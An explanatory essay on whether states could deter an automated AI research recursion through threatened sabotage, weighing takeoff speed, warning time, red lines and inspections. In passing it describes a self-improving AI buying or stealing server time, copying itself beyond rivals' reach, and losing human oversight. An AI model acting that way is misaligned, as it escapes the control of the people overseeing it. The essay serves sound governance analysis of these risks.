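# Takeoff Speed and the Deterrence of Automated AI Research

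## The proposal to deter an AI research recursion, and the timing it depends on

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states developing advanced AI. Each state holds back from starting any AI project that threatens its rivals' survival because it expects them to sabotage it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks (director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then chief executive of the data company Scale AI), proposed the idea. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still strike back.

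Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang single out an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over the whole job of designing their successors, as especially worth deterring. Whether a threat of sabotage can deter a recursion depends on takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI capability rises once AI systems do most or all AI research. A rival needs time to notice a recursion and act, so sabotage would come too late if the recursion were over in days. A recursion that takes years may never produce a lead that anyone would risk a war to prevent.

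### What a recursion is

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, repeats the original definition of a recursion as "fully autonomous AI research and development", which it separates from the AI-assisted research that companies do today. In AI-assisted research, a person picks the question, hands parts of the work to an AI system, reads the results and chooses what to try next. The work may go much faster than it used to, but it still can't continue until a person has done these steps.

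In an AI research recursion, AI systems propose changes to algorithms or training data, write the code, run the experiments on the project's chips and keep what works. They then train a more capable generation, which takes over the job. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites a post in which Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs working this way. Once a project has one system that can do a researcher's job, it can run as many copies as its chips allow.

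If each generation is also better at research than the last, progress can accelerate, perhaps into an intelligence explosion that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. A recursion might not go that far, because fully automated research could still run short of chips or good ideas.

### Why a rival would want to stop it

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a state that builds superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain) could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of the AI, and everyone's security if it loses control.

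On the first branch, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers might quickly develop weapons that nobody else has, perhaps including some that defeat nuclear deterrence. They emphasize the speed at which such a state could develop and field new weapons more than any particular weapon. Promises of good behaviour would not help much. In their example, Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. On the second branch, they argue that a recursion is a likely place to lose control, because AI systems would have broad licence to design their successors with minimal human oversight. That risk would give even allies reason to worry.

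*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which argues for deterrence and cooperation over an AI race, identifies the same two motives: fear of catastrophe, and fear that an opponent will gain a decisive advantage, a lead so large that rivals can no longer defend themselves or undo it. Fear of domination makes sense only if the recursion would open a large lead, but fear of losing control makes sense without one, because a project level with its rivals could still lose control of what it builds.

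### Deterrence, red lines and the escalation ladder

Deterrence makes an action less attractive by attaching a penalty to it. The deterring state usually announces a red line, an act or condition that will trigger its response. MIRI lists what this requires. The other side must be unable to reach the unwanted outcome without crossing the line. The deterring state must be able to explain beforehand what counts as crossing the line and to detect when it happens. The other side must believe that the deterring state has both the means and the will to respond, must expect the harm from the response to outweigh the gain from the action, and must take these things into account when it decides.

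A recursion makes an awkward red line in some respects. Full autonomy is a clear idea, but projects approach it by handing over one part of the research at a time. MIRI compares this to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor never takes a step big enough to justify the response. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line can work without being precise, as with the threat of nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack. They add that states can clarify the line through continuing talks.

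Deterrence theorists also distinguish denial, which persuades the other side that its action will fail, from punishment, which persuades it that it will regret the action even if it succeeds. MAIM is mostly denial. To "maim" a project is to damage it so badly that it cannot continue towards a dangerous result. The proposal arranges the ways of doing this on an escalation ladder, starting with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, followed by overt cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres. The last step is broader hostilities that put non-AI assets at risk, which are partly a form of punishment.

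The lower rungs give the target a chance to back down. Another reason for having them, MIRI notes, is that the attacker may not know how well the milder methods work until it has tried them. Escalating in steps takes time, so a state with little warning may have to skip rungs. The lower rungs may also be unavailable. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of ballistic attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

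The nuclear comparison breaks down in a way that makes timing matter more. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out the nuclear case as a break-even calculation for a state considering a first strike:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here V is the smallest prize that would justify the strike, π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from nuclear war if that fails, and I is the cost of the attempt. If π is one in ten and I is negligible, the prize has to be worth nine times the damage. As π approaches zero, no prize is large enough, and waiting is safe. The paper argues that nothing similar restrains a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level ability, because a leader that attains AGI and keeps it aligned with its own aims dominates the second mover in every domain, leaving no one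 able to retaliate. Immediate total domination is a strong premise, but if anything close to it holds, a rival has to act before the leader attains AGI.

Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption, closer to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme than to nuclear retaliation. A rival sabotages an AI project because it sees a threat coming, without waiting for an attack. A state that relies on preemption needs more warning than one that can retaliate from submarines after absorbing a first strike.

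### Two conditions

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe the central difficulty in terms of "breakout time", the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI capability. Rivals must be able to detect such an advance and respond in less time than that. Barnett and Scher add that once AI systems can automate AI research, breakout times may be very short even with limited computing power.

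It helps to split this into two quantities. The response window runs from the first sign a rival could observe to the point at which disruption no longer prevents a decisive advantage. The response time is how long the rival takes to detect the recursion, judge the evidence, decide what to do and disrupt the project. The first condition for deterrence is then:

detect + judge + decide + disrupt < response window

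Each term can go wrong separately. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) considers detection harder than the proposal implies. States can shorten the total time by overlapping the steps, for instance by preparing an attack while analysts are still arguing about the evidence. They can also increase the time available to act. Barnett and Scher suggest monitoring agreements, which would reveal signs earlier, and dismantling data centres, which would slow a breakout.

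MIRI points out that developers can go back to the last good version of a model after a sabotaged training run, so an attack may undo only some of their progress. If so, the rival has to act in time again once the project recovers. *Against racing to AGI* likewise argues that deterrence is likely to slow AI progress and that a permanent halt is implausible.

The second condition is that an unhindered recursion must offer a lead large enough to justify attacking a nuclear power's data centres, which could start a war. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of the proposal, doubt that either country could gain a decisive lead, given that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a gap of months into a much larger one, because the first country to automate research could scale it up while the other still relied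 on people. The fear of losing control weakens this condition, since it could justify a response to a recursion that gains no lead. It does not weaken the first condition, because a rival that acts too late can't prevent either a decisive lead or a loss of control.

### Three cases, with invented timelines

A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how the conditions are in tension. Suppose the follower is six months behind the leader and will start its own recursion in six months if nothing changes. A recursion multiplies the ordinary speed of progress by *s*. A decisive advantage means being 24 months of ordinary progress ahead, and disruption works at any time before the leader gets that far ahead. The follower needs three months to respond, and the first sign appears on the day the leader's recursion begins.

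After *T* months the leader is 6 + (*s* − 1)*T* months ahead. This holds until month six, when the follower starts its own recursion at the same speed. The lead then stays at 6*s* months.

| Case (all figures invented) | Speed of recursion | Lead becomes decisive | Response lands | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too fast to stop | 10 times ordinary | Day 60 | Day 90 | The follower acts a month too late |
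| Stoppable | 5 times ordinary | Day 135 | Day 90 | Disruption arrives with the lead at 18 months |
| Too slow to matter | 2 times ordinary | Never; the lead levels off at 12 months | Day 90, if at all | The follower catches the same wave and has little reason to risk a war |

With these numbers, the recursion is both dangerous and stoppable only if it runs between four and seven times as fast as ordinary progress. At lower speeds the lead never becomes decisive, and at higher speeds it becomes decisive in under three months, which is too soon to stop it. A decade of research in a year would be a tenfold speedup, which is above this range.

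The band depends on the assumptions, and it shifts toward slower recursions if the follower starts further behind. With an initial gap of twelve months instead of six, a recursion at twice the ordinary speed reaches a 24-month lead just as the follower begins its own, so it becomes worth stopping. A fivefold recursion reaches that lead in three months, which leaves no margin for a three-month response.

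The toy model leaves out a lot, including the possibility that the follower steals the leader's methods, which would shrink the lead. More importantly, it assumes that a recursion runs at constant speed, which is probably wrong. If the recursion accelerated, most of the lead would arrive near the end, and a rival that judged the danger by the lead so far could feel safe for most of the time it had to act.

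### When the window opens and closes

The table measures time from full automation only for convenience. A rival might see earlier signs, such as a new model that can carry out long research tasks unaided, or preparations to run very large numbers of copies. In the toy model, a usable sign two months before the recursion starts lengthens the window in the tenfold case from two months to four, which makes it possible to stop the recursion. The upper limit of the band rises from seven times ordinary speed to nineteen. The lower limit stays the same, since extra warning does not make a small lead more dangerous.

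Early signs are weaker evidence, though. MIRI considers moving the red line back to the capabilities that would make a recursion possible, but finds them hard to isolate, because a model built to excel at programming will probably also be useful for AI research. Secrecy makes the window open later. If the leader in the fivefold case leaves no observable trace for the first two months, the window shrinks to two and a half months, which is too short for a three-month response.

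The end of the window is harder to date than its start. The window could close well before superintelligence. MIRI's example of a decisive capability is a cyberweapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal, and a system could conceivably produce one without surpassing people at nearly everything. The window could also close before any such weapon is ready, if the project has already copied its systems to places rivals cannot reach. Or it could stay open after superintelligence arrives, because new weapons would still have to be built and deployed after they are designed, and sabotage might interrupt that.

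Model results are sensitive to this choice. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) calculates how long an agreement to restrain AI development can hold before one side is tempted to break out. In a variant where the leader's window shrinks as computing power grows, the agreement lasts to month 12.4 if a leader's breakout becomes decisive after 12 months of full-speed progress, and to month 18.9 if it becomes decisive only at the end of the takeoff. In that model, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout is inversely proportional to the window. A follower whose computing power matches the leader's needs only 4.4 months to catch up, rather than 12.0. Deterring such a follower therefore requires roughly 2.7 times the monitoring.

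Time to superintelligence is therefore a poor stand-in for warning time. Suppose a recursion needs twelve months to reach superintelligence. If it stays hidden for the first three months and yields a decisive cyberweapon in the fifth, rivals have two months to respond. If signs appear two months before it starts and the leader needs four months after superintelligence to field anything decisive, they have eighteen. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give a recursion months to years to produce superintelligence, but that range doesn't specify when rivals would detect the recursion or when the leader would gain a decisive capability.

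## The case that a recursion would be slow enough to stop

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed MAIM, hold that a recursion would be fast enough to threaten rivals but slow enough for them to stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a hypothetical AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. Its developer makes 10,000 copies and runs them around the clock. If AI development as a whole then goes ten times faster, a decade of progress takes a year.

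Ten thousand copies at that pace would do the work of a million people, so a tenfold speedup is a modest return. In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), a podcast interview, Hendrycks guesses that OpenAI has about 200 researchers. Compared with a staff of that size, research labour would increase 5,000-fold but the pace of progress only tenfold. The tenfold figure therefore allows for a lot of delay that extra researchers can't remove, such as waiting for experiments to finish on a limited stock of chips. But it is an assumption, and the same million researchers might produce a hundredfold speedup, which would complete a decade of progress in about five weeks.

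A recursion that lasts a year could still open a very large lead. In the toy model, a tenfold speedup turns a six-month head start into a lead equal to five years of ordinary progress. People who hold this view therefore think a recursion can be worth stopping even if it takes longer than a few days.

### Months to years

In an online post that MIRI quotes, Hendrycks says that a recursion "would likely take months and be discernible and disruptable through sabotage". In the interview, he talks about a state starting a process that might give it superintelligence "say a year later". Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the objection that a recursion might take only days or weeks by saying that most projections are for months to years, and they conclude that rivals would have "plenty of time to disrupt".

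They don't name the projections in that passage or make clear whether the projections start from full automation or an earlier stage. Elsewhere in the essay they quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on what would happen if AI could do a decade's worth of research "in a year, or a month". They use the quotation to show that the companies take recursion seriously, and Altman isn't offering a forecast. Still, a decade in a month is 120 times the ordinary speed, which is the bottom of the range they rely on.

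A projection of this kind needs estimates of how fast the research goes and how far it has to go. If superintelligence is ten years of research at the ordinary pace beyond the first fully automated research, a recursion running at tenfold speed reaches it in a year. If it is only three years beyond, the recursion takes under four months. Two forecasters could therefore agree about the speedup and still disagree about whether a rival has time to act.

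The claim that rivals could see a recursion and disrupt it rests mostly on the physical size of frontier AI. Hendrycks argues in the interview that nobody could now run a secret Manhattan Project, because satellites would spot a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert and people would notice if several hundred top researchers went missing. He also thinks American AI companies are easy to spy on. He says a single unpatched flaw in Slack, their staff's messaging service, would let an intruder see nearly everything, and China could put pressure on researchers who have family there. He thinks closing these gaps would take many years and make the companies less competitive.

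Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar argument about sabotage. Frontier data centres hold billions of dollars' worth of hardware and give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground. The supply chains for the best AI chips are fragile enough that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Hendrycks also suggests disabling the power plant next to a data centre, so an attacker might not need to hit the data centre itself. A developer could protect itself against some of this, but the work would be slow and would divert resources from research.

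In this view, the target can neither hide nor harden itself in the months a recursion would take. The evidence for "disruptable" is weaker than the evidence for "discernible", though. MIRI reports that in two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both sides slowed down but kept going. MIRI calls this a limited sample, but had yet to see espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt development in any scenario. A slowdown could still help by giving the rival more time to try something else.

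### Delaney's middle ground

The clearest statement of the trade-off comes from someone who doubts that the regime will emerge. In December 2025 Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reviewed the debate. For simplicity, Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, casts the United States as the leader and China as the state threatening sabotage, and reduces the argument to three premises:

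| Premise | Delaney's credence |
| --- | --- |
| China expects near-total disempowerment if the US alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months | about 60% |
| If both hold, the US backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25%. Delaney treats the premises as largely independent, but the multiplication doesn't require this, because each estimate is already conditional on the earlier premises. But expectations do link the second and third estimates. China is less likely to attack if it thinks the United States would escalate, so a lower third estimate should lower the second.

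Delaney uses takeoff speed mainly as one reason to believe the first premise. China may be blindsided if takeoff is too fast, but if it is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage, and China would have no disempowerment to fear. Delaney writes that a takeoff between these extremes, lasting months to years, "likely gives China time to notice and respond". An unexpected algorithmic breakthrough could still catch China unawares, but he would find that surprising because AI progress has been steady so far.

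The 70% covers everything that bears on whether China expects to be disempowered, including whether superintelligence could overcome a nuclear arsenal, so it is not an estimate that takeoff speed falls in the right range. Delaney says he doesn't endorse every reason he lists. He explains the number in terms of awareness. He expects China's understanding of AI to grow a great deal, but thinks its establishment may find it hard to entertain speculation about decisive advantages.

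Even if the speed question were settled entirely in favour of deterrence, and every other doubt about the first premise were removed, the product of Delaney's probabilities would rise only from 25% to 36%. Most of Delaney's doubt is about whether China would attack and whether the United States would give way. Someone can therefore accept the middle position on speed and still expect the deterrence regime to fail.

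His six-month threshold is lower than it may look. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* puts China about six months behind the United States, so a six-month delay could erase the American lead if China kept working in the meantime. It would do much less to ease the fear of losing control, since both countries could then start a recursion at about the same time.

### Why the line could stay blurry

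Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion is already usable as a red line. They argue that its edges can stay vague because deterrence depends on how each state perceives the risk of going further.

They note that the American threat of nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks has no exact threshold, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. They also point out that the law relies on vague standards like "reasonable", and that tax law, which does without them, is particularly fragile. A rival facing a vague threshold has to leave a margin because it doesn't know how close it can safely come.

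Delaney lists a similar argument about Russian aircraft. It is unclear what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia is probably still more careful than it would be if incursions were certain to go unpunished.

This doesn't mean that any line would work. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that threatening sabotage when a rival reaches "AGI" would be too vague to shape anyone's expectations. If continuing talks fail to clarify the line, they say, the first act of sabotage would show the rival that it has gone too far. Delaney likewise expects China to start low on the escalation ladder, which would leave time to negotiate.

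The examples all involve situations that last a long time. Russia and NATO can learn from one incursion how to handle the next, and no single drone decides the outcome. A recursion might happen only once. The rival also has to carry out the sabotage, wait for the other government to work out what happened, and see whether it changes course. If each round takes a month, a year-long recursion leaves time for several rounds, but a two-month recursion leaves time for only one or two. So the defence of ambiguity depends on the recursion being slow, and it can't also be a reason to stop worrying about speed.

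Sabotage also fails as a warning if the target doesn't recognize it as an attack. If engineers blame a software bug for a corrupted training run, their government learns nothing about what a rival won't tolerate. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on the target knowing who attacked it, because the risk of sabotage deters either way. That seems right if the aim is to make a project look unlikely to succeed.

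If a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence, Hendrycks and Khoja would fall back on inspections and other transparency measures, which would let states enforce earlier red lines with wider safety margins. MIRI considers using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections circular, because the state making the threat needs inspections to know when to carry it out. States could instead threaten things other than dangerous AI projects, but MIRI considers this unprecedented and likely to meet resistance. If states agreed to inspections for some other reason, the circularity would disappear and the fallback would look much stronger.

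### How much of the time is usable

In the same essay, Hendrycks and Khoja explain the danger of a recursion by saying that a developer might gain an overwhelming intelligence advantage "only shortly after undertaking machine-speed AI research". They give a timescale of "months to years" when explaining why rivals could stop it. The two statements seem at first to undermine each other.

The two claims do not strictly contradict each other, because the first is about what might happen during an intelligence explosion and the second is about what most projections show. But if that is the whole explanation, the argument for fearing a recursion relies on fast cases, while the argument for being able to stop it relies on slower ones. The claims also have different endpoints, since an overwhelming advantage need not arrive at the same time as superintelligence.

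Both can most naturally be true of a single recursion if it accelerates. In an example with invented numbers, superintelligence is ten years of ordinary progress away. Research starts at four times the ordinary speed, and the speed doubles after every two years' worth of ordinary progress.

| Ordinary progress completed | Speed during this stage | Time taken | Total time elapsed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
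| Years 0 to 2 | 4 times | 6 months | 6 months |
| Years 2 to 4 | 8 times | 3 months | 9 months |
| Years 4 to 6 | 16 times | 6 to 7 weeks | 10.5 months |
| Years 6 to 8 | 32 times | About 3 weeks | 11.3 months |
| Years 8 to 10 | 64 times | About 11 days | 11.6 months |

The whole process takes almost a year, which fits "months to years". The last six years of progress take under three months, which fits "only shortly after", at least if machine-speed research refers to the later stages.

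If a rival needs three months to respond and disruption works right up to the end, it has to start by about month 8.6, when the project has covered less than 40% of the distance. At a constant tenfold speed, the recursion would take about as long, but the rival could wait until the project was 75% of the way there. In the accelerating case, then, about a year is plenty of time only for a state that is prepared to act early. That state may have to commit itself on fairly thin evidence, which raises the risk of a premature attack.

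The United States would also get less warning than China. Hendrycks thinks China hardly needs to improve its espionage, because American AI is "basically an open book", but he advises the United States to get better at spying on foreign projects. His detailed argument that projects are visible is about China watching America. He says nobody could hide a huge data centre, but seeing the building doesn't reveal whether people or AI systems are directing the research inside.

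Good espionage might not be enough even for China. Delaney notes that more influential figures in China than in America seem to doubt that large language models will scale to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, China could watch a recursion begin and misjudge where it was heading.

Ample warning also doesn't guarantee a response. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that North Korea gambled correctly that nobody would escalate far enough to stop it from getting nuclear weapons. Its rivals had years to act, and the danger was much easier to define than superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks governments might fail to recognize what a rival's AI project was doing, or might think it was probably dangerous but still be unwilling to take large risks over a probability.

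In reply to a similar doubt, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, even when the stakes are low. A state would therefore plausibly have its options ready before a recursion began, which would save a good deal of time. This is weaker evidence that a head of government would use those options against a nuclear power in the first six months, while the project was still moving at only four times the ordinary speed.

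## The case that a recursion could finish before rivals respond

A government with a year to stop a recursion may waste most of it, and one with only a few weeks could fail even if it is determined to act. David Abecassis raises this worry in *Refining MAIM*, which MIRI published in April 2025 in a series that presents its authors' views rather than those of the whole institute.

Abecassis notes Hendrycks's estimate of months and adds that others find it plausible that a recursion could go "too quickly" for a rival to identify it and respond. He doesn't name the others or say how quickly they mean, and he makes no forecast of his own. The phrase "days to weeks" comes from Hendrycks and Khoja's paraphrase of him, so their reply that most projections are for months to years responds to a figure they supplied. Abecassis's main objection, which he introduces with "either way", could still apply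 to a recursion that took several months.

### A line at the last possible moment

Abecassis objects to where the red line is set. He writes that a rival that waits until a project deploys AI systems capable of a recursion is reacting "as late in the game as one could possibly react". Until then, the project may have been doing something everyone tolerates, such as letting AI systems develop software on their own. Soon afterwards, it could have a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. He describes the "breakout" distance between the two as extremely short, and he thinks the close monitoring and fast response it demands are practically unattainable.

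The step to automated AI research is short partly because little has to change. A company whose AI systems already write its software could set the same systems to work on its training code, in the same data centre.

Abecassis sets seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the red line. The other side must be unable to avoid crossing it, and the deterring state must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly.

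A fast recursion mainly weakens the monitoring condition. If a rival needs three months to respond, as in the toy model, and the recursion takes three weeks, the rival has to start responding about ten weeks before the recursion begins. This in turn weakens another of the seven conditions, that the deterring state can credibly carry out its threat, because a developer has little reason to fear an attack that will arrive after it has won.

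A fast recursion does less to undermine the other two red-line conditions. If a recursion is the only route to superintelligence, a developer has to cross the red line to get there, however quickly it does so. A ban on fully autonomous AI research is equally easy to announce whether that research would take a week or a decade to produce superintelligence.

Communication has a different problem, salami slicing. Abecassis expects the help that AI gives researchers to increase smoothly. A sudden recursion could still follow, because a project could approach full autonomy in small steps over several years and then speed up sharply once it no longer has to wait for people. During those years nothing would quite justify an attack by its rival, and in the short period after the speedup an attack would come too late.

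### Where the idea of a very fast takeoff came from

The belief that AI could go from roughly human ability to superintelligence in days is much older than the debate about deterrence. In late 2008, the economist Hanson and the AI theorist Yudkowsky debated in blog posts whether generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, a process they nicknamed "foom". Yudkowsky (2013) later explained in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* what would have to be true for this to happen, using the first nuclear reactor as an illustration.

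In December 1942 physicists at the University of Chicago assembled a pile of uranium and graphite in which each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, slow enough for the physicists to watch the reaction and shut it down after 28 minutes. Growth was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, as fission products broke down further. Without these late neutrons, the multiplication factor would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died away. If the other neutrons alone had given a factor of 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same factor can therefore produce growth 1,200 times faster, depending on how long each round takes.

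For AI, the corresponding factor is the return on using an AI system's work to improve the system. Yudkowsky thought this return would be large and the rounds short, because an AI could rewrite its own software, or buy or steal time on existing servers, without waiting for a new chip factory. He pointed out that an investment returning 1.001-fold in an hour is far better than one returning 100-fold in a year. (Compounded hourly, the first returns more than 6,000-fold in a year.) An AI would therefore pursue the quick gains first. By the time these ran out, he suggested, it might be able to design proteins, order them from laboratories that deliver within days, and use them to build molecular machinery and much faster processors.

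His main evidence that the returns would be large came from human evolution. The fossil record shows no sign that each further improvement in our ancestors' brains took ten times as long as the one before. Evolution is also very inefficient, so AI systems that deliberately improve themselves should do better. This is a reason to doubt that returns diminish steeply, but it is little help in estimating how many days or months each round would take.

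Yudkowsky wrote that the period between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence might be "months or years", or "days or seconds". He assumed, to simplify the problem, that nobody was deliberately trying to impede the AI, and said he was very uncertain what signs it would give or how other parties would react. A theory of deterrence has to account for deliberate interference, warning signs and the reactions of other parties.

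Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, made a similar argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group, summarizes it, a fast takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence lasts minutes to days, a moderate one lasts months or years, and a slow one lasts decades or centuries. A takeoff of several weeks falls between his categories. His model is a single equation:

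rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected the effort to grow, at first because human-level AI would attract investment, and later because the AI would reach a "crossover" after which it would supply most of the effort itself. He also thought recalcitrance might fall. The AI might quickly absorb everything people had written, its owners might buy far more hardware, or somebody might find one last missing insight.

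If the AI does all the work, the effort is proportional to its intelligence, and recalcitrance stays constant, the equation gives exponential growth. The doubling time could be a day or a year, depending on numbers the equation doesn't specify. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely and that he couldn't exclude a slow one. Hendrycks's recursion of several months would count as moderate, so Bostrom's conclusion doesn't favour the fast view over Hendrycks's.

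Some of Bostrom's reasons also look weaker now. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* objects that an AI would probably have read most of the internet on the way to human-level ability, and developers later trained large language models this way. The notes illustrate how weak the feedback can be before crossover. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they would save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement would arrive barely any sooner.

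That example is evidence against a sudden acceleration while people still do most of the work, but it doesn't apply to a recursion, in which AI systems by definition do all of it. A more relevant objection, which the notes attribute to the writer Kevin Kelly, is that faster thinking would soon have to wait for slower processes. In a present-day recursion, those processes would include experiments and training runs on a limited stock of chips, which would slow the recursion as the late neutrons slowed the chain reaction in the Chicago pile.

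*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay that argues against Bostrom's fast takeoff, explains that his case needed one because existing institutions would have effectively no time to hold the AI back if the change took days or hours. The researcher Tom Davidson later described a slower process. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. More recent models of the software feedback loop give a wide range of speeds.

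The older arguments explain how a recursion could finish before any rival could respond, by improving software without waiting for new hardware, but they don't show that it would. The possibility alone may still matter to a state choosing a red line, because the state can't rely on a line at deployed automated research unless it is fairly confident that a recursion wouldn't be that fast.

### Moving the line back to chips and data centres

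A state that lacks this confidence could draw the line earlier. Abecassis first considers drawing it at the capabilities that make a recursion possible, but finds that these are hard to predict and test for, as well as hard to isolate. Developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities, for example. A model can also improve a good deal after its initial training, through further training or "scaffolding", the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks, so a test halfway through development may miss what the finished system can do. A foreign government would have to make the same judgments from a distance, partly by interpreting what the developers seem to believe.

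His preferred lines are earlier still, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, both of which involve large physical facilities. Yudkowsky gives an indirect reason to favour the first. He treats building chip factories as unavoidably slow, so a self-improving AI would work on its software instead. A red line at the factory would give rivals that construction time as warning.

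Barnett and Scher cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which countries reduced their fleets, partly by destroying existing ships, as a precedent for limits of this kind. They suggest that tracking the location of all AI chips could make a secret data centre much less likely, and that states could agree not to put data centres in bunkers or on submarines.

Hardware limits can also come too late. Barnett and Scher warn that existing chips may be sufficient for some of the activities that worry them, and that the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities could start high and fall quickly. Rivals can look for a huge training run, but they may get no early warning if a dangerous step requires only a little more training of an existing model.

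The problem is worse once somebody has built AI that can automate AI research. Barnett and Scher suggest that countries might then have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones. This would be difficult to verify, because a country could dismantle most of its data centres and still keep a copy of the model. Hardware limits are therefore most useful if they are in place before the first automated researcher exists.

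This remedy has a large drawback. Abecassis says that it would delay some other benefits of advanced AI, since it would aim to forestall advanced AI development altogether. A limit on chips can't easily restrict projects to automate AI research without also restricting projects to develop medicines. Barnett and Scher favour an eventual international halt, yet they list slower benefits among its drawbacks and say that it might take decades of research before development could safely resume.

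A state gives up much less by obeying a red line at a recursion than by obeying a limit on all advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja want to tie the threat of sabotage to especially risky methods, so that a rival has a reason to choose safer ones. A limit on all advanced AI leaves a state no such alternative, so it will probably take a stronger threat to make it comply.

The threat may also be harder to believe, because a government would have to risk a confrontation over factories and data centres years before anyone could show that a recursion had begun. Abecassis asks why states don't already use threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, to stop AI progress. He leaves the question for future research, though his remedy depends on the answer.

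### Can threats win the inspections they need?

Hendrycks and Khoja would rather keep the line at a recursion. Their fallback is to enforce earlier lines through transparency measures, such as checks on the location of chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. This could avoid many of the drawbacks of a limit on hardware, because an inspector who could tell what the chips were doing might allow medical research and object only to steps towards automated AI research.

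Getting the inspectors in is difficult because of the circularity that Abecassis objects to. A rival that knows the other state can't yet monitor the line has little reason to take the threat of sabotage seriously, and so little reason to open its data centres.

Threatening something other than dangerous AI projects would avoid this circularity, and Abecassis notes that a state may have no better option short of war. He adds that any transparency obtained by coercion would need the utmost scrutiny before anyone trusted it.

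The problem may not be entirely circular, because states start with some information. Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can begin with what each country can do alone and develop into a system of international verification. Rough intelligence might support a rough threat, which might win limited access, which would support a more precise threat. That could work if a recursion takes many months, since a state with an ambiguous report would have time to check it. If a recursion could take weeks, the state needs precise monitoring before the recursion begins, and rough intelligence isn't enough to start with. The circularity objection is therefore strongest when a recursion would be fast, which is also when inspections matter most.

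The earlier lines that Abecassis proposes might be a better starting point. A state can see large data centres and chip factories without the rival's cooperation, so it could threaten those first and offer to relax the limits in return for inspections. The rival would face a broad limit only until the inspections were working. But the state would still begin by threatening facilities that mostly did ordinary work, and the rival might not believe the threat.

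## The case that a slow recursion needs no bright line

If a recursion ran slowly, a state might not need limits on chips and data centres, which are an expensive way to gain warning time. Rivals could watch the leader's progress, copy what worked and stay close behind. No single advance would threaten their survival, so they would have little reason to risk a war over one.

Wildeford and Delaney supplied the main argument for this view in their original critique of MAIM, although they do not say that a line is unnecessary. They doubt that either country could gain a decisive lead, partly because capabilities advanced at what they call "a digestible pace" from 2022 to 2025, with China only about six months behind. If AI continues to improve without a sudden jump, perhaps no country will ever pull far ahead.

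In his later review, Delaney adds that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically make the United States supreme, because supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities. *Against racing to AGI* illustrates this with numbered levels of capability. A state at level 30 might dominate a state at level 15 but not one at level 29.

But the six-month gap comes from a period when people did the research, so it shows how quickly one group of human researchers can catch up with another. A recursion would change how much the leader gets done in six months.

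### How a follower stays close

Fast-following means staying just behind a leader by reusing what the leader has discovered. A follower can train its own model on the answers the leader's model gives to customers, which is called distillation. It can steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which anyone with suitable computers can run. Or, knowing only that an approach worked, it can work out the details itself. *Against racing to AGI* cites an argument by Brundage and Werner that catching up is easier than leading, because adding computing power and data brings diminishing returns.

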